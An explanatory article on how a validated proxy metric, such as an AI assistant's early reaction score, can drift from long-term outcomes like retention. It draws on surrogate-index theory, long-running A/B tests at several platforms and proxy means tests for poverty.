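# Drift between a proxy reward and true outcomes after deployment

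## What a validated proxy reward is and how its validity can drift

A proxy reward is a quickly measured signal that stands in for an outcome too slow, noisy or costly to use directly. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*: medical researchers use CD4 white blood cell counts in place of deaths from AIDS, and online platforms use the diversity of what people consume in place of how often they return in the long run. Engineers optimise a system for the proxy, or use it to choose between candidate changes, and expect the outcome to improve too. Below, S is the proxy and Y is the true outcome.

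A careful team checks the proxy S against randomised experiments before relying on it. Drift is a change in the relation between S and the true outcome Y after that check. S may keep rising as before while Y rises less, stays flat or falls.

### Experiments, effects and validation

The usual check relies on A/B tests, in which a company gives a changed product to randomly chosen users and leaves the others with the existing one. Because assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the later difference between them estimates the treatment effect of the change. If 41.0% of the treated group and 40.5% of the control group are still active after 60 days, the estimated effect on 60-day retention is 0.5 percentage points.

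*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) describes how large technology companies normally launch features. A team builds a feature, tests it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks, and takes promising results to a review that decides whether to launch it to all users. Sixty-day retention cannot be measured by then. Product teams often call a long-term outcome like this their north star. It also tends to be noisy, so a team may fail to detect a real effect on it even after waiting.

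Validation uses past experiments in which someone waited to measure the true outcome, Y, as well as the proxy, S. Each experiment gives two numbers, its effect on S and its effect on Y. Plotting these pairs shows whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the outcome. The slope of the line through the points is the effect slope.

In an invented example, the team behind an AI assistant wants people to keep using it, so its true outcome is the percentage of users still active after 60 days. Its proxy is a reaction score from 0 to 100, which the team calculates from users' responses to answers in the first week. Past experiments give an effect slope of 0.38, meaning that retention rose by 0.38 percentage points for each point a change added to the score. A new change that adds 2 points to the score should then raise retention by 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 percentage points, or 7,600 more retained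 users per million.

### Two relations between proxy and outcome

A person's reaction score also helps predict whether that person will stay. This individual-level prediction, written E[Y | S, X], is the average outcome among people with a given proxy value S and given characteristics X, such as country or account age. It is easy to estimate from ordinary usage records, but it compares different people, whereas the effect slope describes what happens to a population when a change moves its scores.

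*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that free time confounds the relationship between engagement and retention on subscription platforms. People with more free time use the service more now and are also more likely to keep paying later. Engagement therefore predicts retention well, but an analyst who treats this relationship as causal will overestimate how much a rise in engagement improves retention.

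For example, suppose a user's score, S, is the sum of free time, U, and unrelated influences of equal variance, so that U accounts for half of the variance in S. Suppose also that retention, Y, rises by 0.38 for each point of S and by another 1.6 for each point of U. If U is unmeasured, a regression of Y on S across users has a slope of 0.38 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.18. That slope is useful for identifying who will stay. But for a change that raises everyone's score by 2 points without giving anyone more free time, it predicts 2.36 points of retention, about three times the true 0.76. If the direct contribution of S were zero instead of 0.38, scores would still predict retention with a slope of 0.8, but raising them without adding free time would not change retention.

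A change can even move the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* describes a change that strongly raises engagement among subscribers who are unlikely to leave and slightly lowers it among those who are very likely to leave. As a result, average engagement rises while retention falls. Statisticians call this form of sign reversal the surrogate paradox.

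There is some evidence that a metric's level and the treatment effect on it change differently over time. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at the delivery platform DoorDash to forecast effects at day 55 from the first 20 days. They tested whether one set of coefficients could link early to late values for both the average level of a metric in the control group and the treatment effect on it, and found that it could not (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). In another regression that included the early effects, the control group's early levels did not detectably improve the forecast of the late effect (p = 0.36). An analyst who learned the trend from levels and applied it to effects would therefore have used the wrong trend. These results are for group averages, so they bear only indirectly on predictions about individuals.

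### The surrogate index and its two assumptions

Many companies nonetheless start from the individual-level prediction because they have plenty of usage records but few long experiments. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain when this is legitimate in *The Surrogate Index* (journal version 2026). Their surrogate index, E[Y | S, X], is estimated from historical data that include the outcome Y. In a new experiment where Y is not yet known, the analyst uses the index to predict each participant's outcome, then compares the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

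When the relations are linear, this calculation needs only multiplication and addition. If a school policy raises mathematics and reading scores, for example, the analyst estimates its effect on graduation by multiplying each increase by that score's coefficient in a regression of graduation on both scores, then adding the results.

If treatment is randomly assigned, the answer equals the true effect on Y under two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, which Prentice formulated in 1989, requires treatment and outcome to be independent among people with the same proxies S and characteristics X, so that knowing who received the treatment would not improve the forecast of Y. The treatment must therefore affect Y only through the proxies. Athey and colleagues mention class size as a doubtful case, because smaller classes may raise later earnings through non-cognitive skills that test scores do not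 fully capture.

Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect of treatment on Y passes through S, if something unmeasured affects both S and Y. Suppose free time raises both a user's reaction score and their chance of staying, and compare two users with the same high score, one treated and one not. The change raised the treated user's score, so that user probably has less free time than the other and is more likely to leave. Treatment therefore helps predict Y at a fixed S, which violates surrogacy.

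The other assumption, comparability, is that the relation between the proxies and the outcome is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment. According to Athey and colleagues, earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. Drift is a failure of comparability over time. The historical relation was correct for the users and changes at the time, but it no longer holds.

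An effect slope estimated from experiments avoids the free-time problem, but it still requires past and new experiments to be comparable. Tripuraneni and colleagues studied 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system and assumed that the true effects in all experiments, past and new, come from one common distribution. They call this assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own checks.

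Athey and colleagues also derive the size of the error. If surrogacy holds and comparability fails, the true effect minus the predicted effect equals

E[ (μ_new(S, X) − μ_old(S, X)) × (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

Here μ_old is the surrogate index in the historical data and μ_new its counterpart in the new experiment, over whose participants the average runs. The term ρ(X) is the probability that a person with characteristics X received the treatment, and ρ(S, X) is the same probability once the person's proxies are known too. With a single proxy, no other characteristics and straight lines in both periods, the expression shrinks to

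(new slope − old slope) × effect on S

The predicted effect of a change doesn't depend on the line's constant term. If everyone becomes three percentage points less likely to stay, whatever their score, the prediction for each individual is wrong, but the predicted effect of a change is still right. Only drift in the slope matters for decisions about what to launch. The error it causes grows with the movement in the proxy S, so it is largest for teams that move S the most.

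Optimisation can also break surrogacy. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a researcher uses clicks on an advertisement as a proxy for purchases. People click on informative advertisements because the item interests them, so clicks are correlated with purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the item. People who click on it buy less often than people who click on an informative advertisement, so the type of advertisement still affects purchases after accounting for clicks. Teaching to the test breaks surrogacy in the same way. Athey and colleagues suggest adding proxies, such as time spent on the website, which should reduce the bias but may not remove it.

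Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, treat a closely related case as a failure of comparability. They ran experiments on discounts for digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*, with reading habits among the proxies for long-term revenue. Perhaps only very dedicated subscribers read certain kinds of article. If an intervention leads less dedicated subscribers to read them too, reading them no longer indicates dedication as it did in the historical data. The two assumptions are not sharply distinct when the intervention itself changes the relation between proxy and outcome. Yang and colleagues add that comparability could also fail if the publisher changes what it counts as reading an article.

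### What a good validation looks like

Athey and colleagues prove that, taken together, these assumptions have no testable implications as long as Y is missing from the new experiment. To check them, someone has to keep an experiment running until Y is observed and then compare it with what the proxy predicted.

Athey and colleagues tested a surrogate index on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They estimated the index using data from three sites and applied it to the randomised trial at a fourth, Riverside. The measured effect on average quarterly employment at Riverside over nine years was 6.4 percentage points. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and aid, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly double the nine-year effect, because the programme's benefit faded.

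One success of this kind is weak evidence. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an accurate prediction in one experiment does not imply accurate predictions in others, and that with many trials an analyst could estimate the distribution of prediction errors.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a broader check in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, using 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix with 1,098 test arms (versions under trial). For each arm, they compared the measured effect on the outcome averaged over 63 days with a surrogate index that used only the first 14 days of the same outcome.

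| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | about 95% | both readings led to the same statistical conclusion |
| Precision | 79% | of the arms that the two-week index would have shipped, the share that the two-month reading would also have shipped |
| Recall | 65% | of the arms that the two-month reading would have shipped, the share that the index picked up |

"Shipped" here means a positive and statistically significant reading. The index would not have led Netflix to launch any change that the two-month measurement showed to be significantly harmful, but it would have missed about a third of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because a company could make up for the misses by running about 53% more two-week tests (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and the shorter cycle frees more capacity than that.

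The 95% figure should be discounted somewhat, because it counts an arm as a match whenever both readings were inconclusive. The two readings also partly overlap, since the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to compute the index, or 22% of the window. In addition, early values of an outcome are much more closely related to that outcome than a reaction score is to retention. Precision and recall are more informative than the 95% figure.

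Even at face value, the study supports a decision rule for only one kind of test, on one service, over two months. It contains no information about month six, and the rule does not automatically transfer to other kinds of change. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that industry practitioners generally agree that a surrogate index performs well only among experiments of the same class. The DoorDash data are consistent with this, since Hartog and colleagues found that, for about 77% of some 1,000 metrics, the 50 experiments with the most similar early effects followed a detectably different relation from the rest.

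Later changes are the hardest to account for. Zhang and colleagues assume in their capacity argument that true effects keep the same distribution however many experiments a company runs. But once a company uses an index to decide launches, engineers learn what moves it, and the true effects in the next 200 tests may have a different distribution. Yang and colleagues allowed for a changing environment in their second experiment at the *Globe* by continuing to assign offers partly at random after they had learned a targeting policy, so that they could update it for future subscribers.

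### Drift, or a proxy that was always wrong

Suppose the assistant's team tests another change a year after its validation, and this change also adds 2 points to the reaction score. If the effect slope has fallen to 0.08, retention rises by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 points, or 1,600 people in a million instead of 7,600. The simplified formula gives the difference as (0.08 − 0.38) × 2 = −0.60 points. The first week's results look the same in both cases, because S rises by 2 either way and the figure for Y won't be available for nearly two months.

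A lower slope can turn a gain into a loss even if the slope stays positive. Suppose the change also makes answers slower, which lowers retention by 0.3 points but doesn't affect the reaction score. The net effect on retention is a gain of 0.46 points at the old slope and a loss of 0.14 points at the new one. The team still launches the change, because the reaction score rises by the same 2 points.

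A slope of 0.08 measured today does not by itself establish drift, since the proxy may have been misspecified from the start. The team may have mistaken the individual-level slope for the effect slope, or noise common to the two measured effects may have inflated its first estimate. The team can check by reanalyzing the old experiments. If a sounder analysis of them also yields 0.08, the relation never changed and the original validation was wrong. If they still yield 0.38 while recent experiments of the same kind yield 0.08, with margins of error narrow enough to tell the two apart, the relation has drifted. A better analysis of the old data can fix a misspecified proxy, but a drifted one needs new experiments, and the slope they yield may also drift.

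Four processes can cause such a fall. Users adapt to the system, so a reaction that once accompanied lasting satisfaction becomes a habit or wears off. The user population changes, or people use the system for different purposes than they did when the team measured the slope. Optimisation favours changes that raise the score without improving retention. Finally, the deployed system alters the data it generates, including the data the team would use to recheck the slope.

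## How users adapt to a deployed system

People respond to a product differently once they know it. After six months with an AI assistant, a user has learned which answers to rely on, which suggestions to ignore and what seems to happen after a thumbs-down. Experimenters call this user learning. It can change the proxy, the true outcome or the relation between them even when the system stays the same.

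### Novelty

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta et al., 2021) describes two patterns in experiments at Microsoft. A novelty effect shrinks over time because users try something new and then lose interest, while a primacy effect grows as users adopt the change.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on the msn.com homepage in which Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the neighbouring button by 27% and clicks on the page as a whole by 4.7%. The increase in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking, and tried the next button too, until they learned that the page had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment midway to avoid annoying more users.

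Novelty mainly changes the proxy. Suppose a change in the AI assistant's tone raises the reaction score by 2 points in the first week, but 1.5 of those points fade by the second month. If only the lasting 0.5 points affect retention, at 0.38 percentage points per point, retention rises by 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 percentage points instead of the 0.76 expected from the full 2 points. The effect slope measured against the first-week rise is then 0.19 / 2 = 0.095.

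This counts as drift only if novelty played a smaller part in the team's validation experiments. If three quarters of every past gain had also faded, the team would have measured a slope of 0.095 and the forecast would have been right. The slope falls when a team moves from changes users barely notice to changes they notice immediately.

An effect can fade without any user learning. In another Microsoft experiment, an application showed users a page about new features the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.07% in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues treat this as user learning. However, both groups saw the same page on every later launch, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned.

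Practitioners disagree about how much novelty matters. At the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised, most participants agreed that effects often change in size after the first few days, but some doubted that this would alter many decisions. One platform discards the first few days of data, which removes the effect of brief confusion like that on msn.com, but not the effect of learning that takes months.

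### How Google separates learned from immediate effects

Slow learning by users is hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how Google's search users become less willing to click on ads ("ads blindness") or more willing ("ads sightedness"). They kept the same users, identified by browser cookies, in treatment or control for months. The difference between the groups combined the immediate effect of the new ads with the effect of what users had learned. The learned effect was usually much smaller, and seasons and other product updates could change the immediate effect by more than the entire learned effect. They found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design.

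Google's simplest design adds a post-period, in which both groups get the same system again after several months. Any remaining difference in behaviour then comes from what users saw before. A similar comparison before the experiment checks that the groups were alike to begin with. The drawback is that there is no result until the treatment has ended.

To follow learning as it happens, Google runs another experiment alongside the first. It serves the same new version, but to a different random set of users each day, drawn from a large pool that almost always receives the old version. On any given day there are three groups to compare:

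- control users, with average behaviour b
- users who see the new version today only, with b + τ, where τ is the immediate effect
- users who have seen the new version since the start, with b + τ + δ, where δ is the learned effect

Subtracting the one-day group's result from the long-exposed group's leaves the learned effect, δ. Seasonal changes in b or τ affect both groups equally, so they cancel out. Suppose that on day 30 the control users make 100 ad clicks per thousand searches, the one-day users 106 and the long-exposed users 101. The immediate effect is then +6 and the learned effect is −5. An ordinary A/B test would show only their total, +1.

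Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning in this way for 10 system changes that varied the number of ads or the ranking algorithm. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the results reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

δ(t) = δ_final × (1 − e^(−λt))

where λ sets the speed of learning. The half-life, the time until half of the learning has taken place, is 0.693 / λ. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media the effects of ranking changes on daily active users have a half-life of around one month. Borrowing that figure for the example gives λ = 0.0231 per day. If the immediate effect stays at +6 and the learned effect eventually reaches −10, the curve runs as follows.

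| Day | Share of learning complete | Learned effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | +6.0 |
| 7 | 15% | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| 14 | 28% | −2.8 | +3.2 |
| 30 | 50% | −5.0 | +1.0 |
| 60 | 75% | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| 90 | 88% | −8.8 | −2.8 |
| Final | 100% | −10.0 | −4.0 |

The total turns negative at about day 40. A two-week test would show an average gain of about 4.5 clicks, so the team would launch a change that eventually reduces clicks by 4.

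If the learning rate is known, the team can forecast the final learned effect from an early reading. At day 14 it divides the learned effect of −2.8 by 0.28 and gets −10. But the division multiplies any measurement error by 3.6, and the forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate. With a half-life of 60 days instead of 30, the same reading would imply a final effect of about −18.5.

Google's users learned to click on ads more often in some cases and less often in others. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, attributes these learned effects to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. Hohnhold and colleagues used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measures of quality. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking auction to give more weight to users'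 satisfaction after a click. Google also cut the number of ads on smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

The evidence behind the prediction model is thin by Google's standards. It comes from a small number of studies, each about three months long, and several tested similar changes. The model does not cover changes to the user interface, whose effects were much harder to predict. Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether their results merely reflected a peculiarity of people who keep their cookies for a long time. They think this unlikely, because ad quality would not then be expected to predict the results, and because larger doses of treatment produced larger effects. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learned effects in Google's mobile studies were still growing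 after many weeks of treatment, so the final values are partly extrapolated.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs only the usual two groups. It takes the change in the treated group since the first period and subtracts the change in the control group:

δ(t) = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

Sadeghi and colleagues compared their method with their version of Google's design in a simulated 14-day experiment with a true decay rate of 1/3 per day. Their method gave an estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. Google's design, which has to split the users into 14 groups, gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107. However, their method assumes that the immediate effect stays constant. If a change has a larger immediate effect in December than in November, the estimate of learning includes the difference. Sadeghi and colleagues think serious distortions of this kind are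 rare, but such distortions led Google to redesign its experiments. Their method is adequate for a large novelty effect that fades within days, but Google's design is safer for small effects that build up over months.

### Trust and habit

Users learn from experience whether they can trust an ad, a notification or a search result. Disappointing experiences make them less likely to respond the next time, as in ads blindness. A proxy that counts early responses as successes is measured before users have judged whether responding was worthwhile, so it misses the later change in outcome.

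Sigerson and colleagues summarise three experiments that fit this account. In one, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted queries as engagement could have mistaken the extra effort for success.

In one experiment, Facebook filtered notifications so that users received only relevant ones. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Based on the early results alone, the change would have looked like a failure. Teams rarely keep running an experiment that seems to be doing harm, so they are unlikely to discover when early results are misleading.

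In an experiment that lasted more than a year, Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting for the user. Daily active users rose by 7% soon after the start, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. A forecast based on the early result would have been 2.8 times the later effect. The two figures alone don't show whether users grew tired of badges or learned that badges rarely led to anything interesting.

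The trust users have learned also affects how they respond to later changes and experiments. In Google's post-periods, people who saw identical ads clicked at different rates because of the ads they had seen months before. If the assistant's users have learned to ignore its suggestions, better suggestions may increase retention less than they would have when the team validated its proxy. The link between proxy and outcome would then have changed, even though the users are the same people.

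Users' habits further delay the outcome. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora between June 2014 and April 2016. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to nine combinations of three, four or six ad breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break, and kept them there for 21 months. A separate control group received Pandora's standard schedule. Because some ad slots went unsold and the experiment covered only mobile listening, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

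Listening fell in proportion to the number of ads. By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced total hours by about 2.1%. But the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% at the end, so a one- or two-month test could have understated the final effect by a factor of three. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a small change in the number of ads, and that listening habits weaken gradually.

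These figures roughly fit an exponential curve. If a third of the effect had appeared after six weeks, the half-life would be about two and a half months. After a year, 96% of the effect would have appeared, 2.3 times as much as at two months. Sigerson and colleagues likewise say that Pandora's effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Google found a common learning rate across its own ad changes, but that rate clearly should not be applied to every service.

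A proxy based on session length would have missed most of the decline in listening, because only about 18% of it came from fewer hours on the days when people listened. Another 42% came from active listeners using Pandora on fewer days, and 40% from people not listening at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues caution that this breakdown is approximate, because the listeners who minded the ads most may have left early.

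The effects of advertising do not always grow over time. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn* (2019) reports that, over the first three months of an experiment, the long-term effect was much smaller than the short-term one, and that more and less active members adapted differently. The evidence is weak because its authors withdrew the preprint, and three months would not have been long enough to see the full effect at Pandora. Still, a team cannot assume that it needs to scale up every early effect on its outcome.

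### Users who steer the system

Some users change their behaviour deliberately because they expect the system to learn from it. Someone may like a song to get more from the same artist, or skip a guilty pleasure to avoid a week of similar songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this strategization and distinguish it from naive use. A naive user responds to each item, Z, with the behaviour, B, that gives the greatest immediate benefit, U(Z, B). A strategic user chooses a way of behaving that maximises the expected total over all T recommendations:

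E[ U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ]

A recommendation algorithm chooses later items based on a user's earlier behaviour, so a strategic user may accept a worse experience now to get better recommendations later. If real users do this, their behaviour should depend on how they think the algorithm works and whether they expect future recommendations from it.

Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Everyone had a five-minute warm-up followed by another five-minute session. Between the two, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more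 weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

In one experiment, participants who thought likes and dislikes counted most toward their recommendations used them 1.9 times as often as those who thought listening time counted most. Participants who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described clearly strategic behaviour on real platforms, such as ignoring content they enjoyed, browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

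People who hear that likes matter may simply take it as a request to use the button, but Cen and colleagues argue that such compliance cannot be the main explanation. Their more convincing evidence is that participants also responded to the promise of recommendations, which did not tell them to do anything in particular. However, the experiment covered ten minutes of listening and told participants what to believe about the algorithm. It did not measure how quickly people form such beliefs on their own, or whether strategic users stay longer.

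Strategic behaviour changes the link between proxy and outcome directly, because the same reaction no longer indicates the same degree of satisfaction. Suppose the assistant's users learn that their ratings shape future answers and begin to react 1.9 times as often to answers of the same quality. If the reaction score changes in proportion, any given improvement now moves it 1.9 times as far. Each point of the score then corresponds to 0.38 / 1.9 = 0.20 percentage points of retention, even if the answers are no worse than before. A change that adds 2 points to the score therefore raises retention by 0.40 percentage points instead of 0.76.

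### How often effects reverse

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities whether short tests routinely give the wrong answer, as experiments such as Facebook's and Bing's might suggest. The organisers drafted propositions from public evidence and their own experience, the group discussed them for eight hours, and the organisers then revised them with the participants. The resulting paper records what the participants agreed on, with public evidence where it exists, but does not count reversals in a defined sample of experiments.

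Most participants thought that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run effects, and that the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. They named three exceptions:

- changes to content quality or relevance, such as those at Facebook and Bing
- "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue until players leave
- pricing experiments with lead-day bias, a distortion related to how far in advance customers book

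Two further content-quality cases are Facebook's minimal-integrity holdout and a YouTube test that ranked sensational videos lower.

There is some systematic evidence that short-run effects are informative about long-run ones. Microsoft researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* compared 70 metrics with the long-run effect on the north star metric across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The short-run effect on the north star itself had the highest correlation with the long-run effect, although it was also the hardest to detect.

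Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so platforms reserve them for their most important changes. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects in either direction, especially those that are obviously harmful, which they stop earliest. The long experiments that remain may therefore contain fewer reversals than the full set would, or more if companies deliberately extend tests they are unsure about.

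The supporting studies could also have missed some reversals. Microsoft's search would have missed a clear early gain that turned into a loss too small to be statistically significant. The Netflix comparison of 200 tests ended after 63 days, whereas Facebook's notification result took up to a year to reverse. Even a low reversal rate matters when companies run many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 a year. If one in 200 reversed, such a platform would have at least 50 misleading results annually.

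More importantly, most of this evidence, like the Netflix comparison, compares a metric with a later measurement of the same metric. It is therefore only weak evidence that an effect on a reaction score has the same sign as an effect on retention. Many changes to an assistant's answers also change content quality, and the workshop's participants expected more reversals in that category.

Sigerson and colleagues say that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change under test might be to the language model or its instructions. But the long experiments they cite on how effects change over time come from search, social media, video, music and travel services, and the one-month half-life is an estimate for social media rankings. The assistant's team would have to measure the half-life for its own product, for example by giving a new version to some users for months and to a new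 random group each day.

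## Shifts in the population and in how the system is used

An effect slope is an average over the people who use a system and the things they use it for, so it can fall even if no user behaves differently. A year after launch, an AI assistant may have fewer newcomers, or its newcomers may be students who want help with essays, where earlier ones were programmers. The team can correct the slope with data it already has if only the mix of groups has changed and the relation between proxy and outcome still holds within each group, but it needs new outcome data if that relation has changed within a group.

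### When the mix of users changes

Suppose that 80% of the people in the assistant's validation experiments were new users and 20% were experienced. Among new users, each point that a change adds to the reaction score raises 60-day retention by 0.5 percentage points. Among experienced users each point lowers retention by 0.1, perhaps because they enjoy chattier answers but get less work done with them. The overall effect slope is then

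0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.38

A year later, only 30% of users are new:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = 0.08

A change that adds 2 points to the score still raises retention by 1 percentage point among new users and lowers it by 0.2 among experienced ones, as it did at validation. The overall gain in retention has dropped from 0.76 percentage points to 0.16 because new users make up a smaller share of the total. If that share fell below a sixth, changes that raised the score would reduce overall retention.

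This arithmetic assumes that a change moves the score equally in both groups. If it doesn't, each group counts in proportion to its size multiplied by the movement in its score:

slope = (w₁d₁β₁ + w₂d₂β₂) / (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

Here w is a group's share of users, d is the effect on its score and β is its own slope. Suppose the mix is still 80/20, but a new feature raises the score by 1 point among new users and 6 points among experienced ones. The average rise is 2 points, as before, but retention rises by only 0.28 points, so the slope is 0.14. The slope can therefore fall even if the mix of users stays the same, because engineers start building features for a different group. Sigerson and colleagues similarly warn that a surrogate index learned from older notification experiments can go out of date as the kinds of experiments change.

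If only the mix of users has changed, the team can average the old group slopes using today's shares. Equivalently, it can reweight the participants in the old experiments to match today's mix, giving each new user a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and each experienced user a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. A surrogate index makes the same adjustment if it includes account age as a user characteristic and allows the slope to vary with it.

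Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between the proxy and the outcome has changed. Suppose the mix is still 80/20, but the slope among new users has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. The overall slope is again 0.08, while the reweighted estimate stays at 0.38.

| Situation | Share of new users | Slope, new users | Slope, experienced users | True overall slope | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
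| At validation | 80% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mix has changed | 30% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Relation has changed | 80% | 0.125 | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Both have changed | 30% | 0.125 | −0.1 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

If both have changed, the reweighted estimate has the wrong sign.

Whether a team can reweight depends partly on what it records. Suppose the slope is 0.625 among new users who need the assistant for work and zero among those who use it casually. If the share who need it for work falls from 80% to 20%, the slope for new users as a whole falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A team that knows only account age will conclude that the relation among new users has changed, while one that also knows what people use the assistant for will see another change in the mix of users, which it can correct for.

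The team must record these characteristics before introducing the change it is testing. If a new feature leads some people to start using the assistant for work, the work users in the treated group are no longer comparable with those in the control group.

Finer groups also make the estimates less precise. Experienced users made up a fifth of the validation sample, so an effect measured among them alone has a standard error about 2.2 (√5) times as large as one measured in the whole sample. An error of 0.1 in their slope would have shifted the overall slope by 0.02 under the old mix, but shifts it by 0.07 under the new one. If no experiment covered a group, the team has no slope for it to reweight.

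### Who is missing from a short test

The users in an experiment already differ from the long-run population at validation. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments can include too many highly active users, which they call activity bias, and miss anyone who doesn't use the platform during the test.

Suppose half of the assistant's users open it every day, and each of the others has a one-in-30 chance of opening it on any given day. A seven-day test includes every daily user, but each occasional user has a 1 − (29/30)⁷ = 21% chance of being included. Daily users therefore make up 83% of the test sample but 50% of the population. If a change raises retention by 1 percentage point among daily users and has no effect on the others, the test shows a gain of 0.83 points, while the gain across all users is 0.5 points.

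A longer test reduces the bias, since 87% of the occasional users would appear within 60 days. Alternatively, the team can give each occasional user in the seven-day test a weight of 1 / 0.21, or about 4.7. This works if the occasional users who appeared that week resemble those who didn't.

A constant activity bias is an error in the original validation, not drift. The relation drifts if the difference between the test sample and the population grows, for example because the company acquires new users. People who join next year are missing from every experiment the team has already finished. If the assistant launches in another country, the relation between reactions and retention may never have been measured for the new users. Sigerson and colleagues list missing users as an open problem because effects on them may differ systematically, and the long-run effect then cannot be identified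 without further assumptions.

### How fast poverty scores go out of date

Anti-poverty programmes provide some of the best measurements of how quickly a proxy loses accuracy, because household surveys measure the true outcome, consumption, repeatedly over many years. Governments without reliable income records often use a proxy means test to decide who receives aid. They record simple characteristics of each household, such as the number of rooms and children and whether it has indoor plumbing. A model trained on a smaller survey then uses these characteristics to predict whether the household is poor.

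In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured this decay with nationwide surveys from four African countries over ten years. To simulate an outdated test, they trained a model on one survey round and compared its predictions for other households with what those households consumed in later rounds.

With an up-to-date test, the inclusion and exclusion error rates averaged 42.4%. They rose by 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, so at this rate errors would reach about 51% after five years and 56% after eight. In a version covering six countries, Aiken and colleagues estimated that accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

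Aiken and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. "Data decay" occurs because households change while the government still holds records of their old characteristics. "Model decay" occurs because the same characteristics no longer indicate the same level of consumption. Data decay contributed about three times as much to the loss as model decay.

A government can fix data decay by revisiting households and recording the same simple characteristics, but to fix model decay it has to measure consumption. Online platforms have less trouble with data decay because they record their proxies continuously. Model decay, which is the smaller part of the total decay, is closer to a change in the relation between proxy and outcome within a group. After weighing survey costs against misdirected benefits, Aiken and colleagues recommend that most programmes update both the data and the model every one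 to three years.

These results concern predictions about individual households, so they don't show how quickly an effect slope would change, but they do separate changes in people's circumstances from the other causes of drift. The researchers built the scores themselves from survey data, so households had no chance to adapt to them and no programme had optimised for them, but the scores still went out of date.

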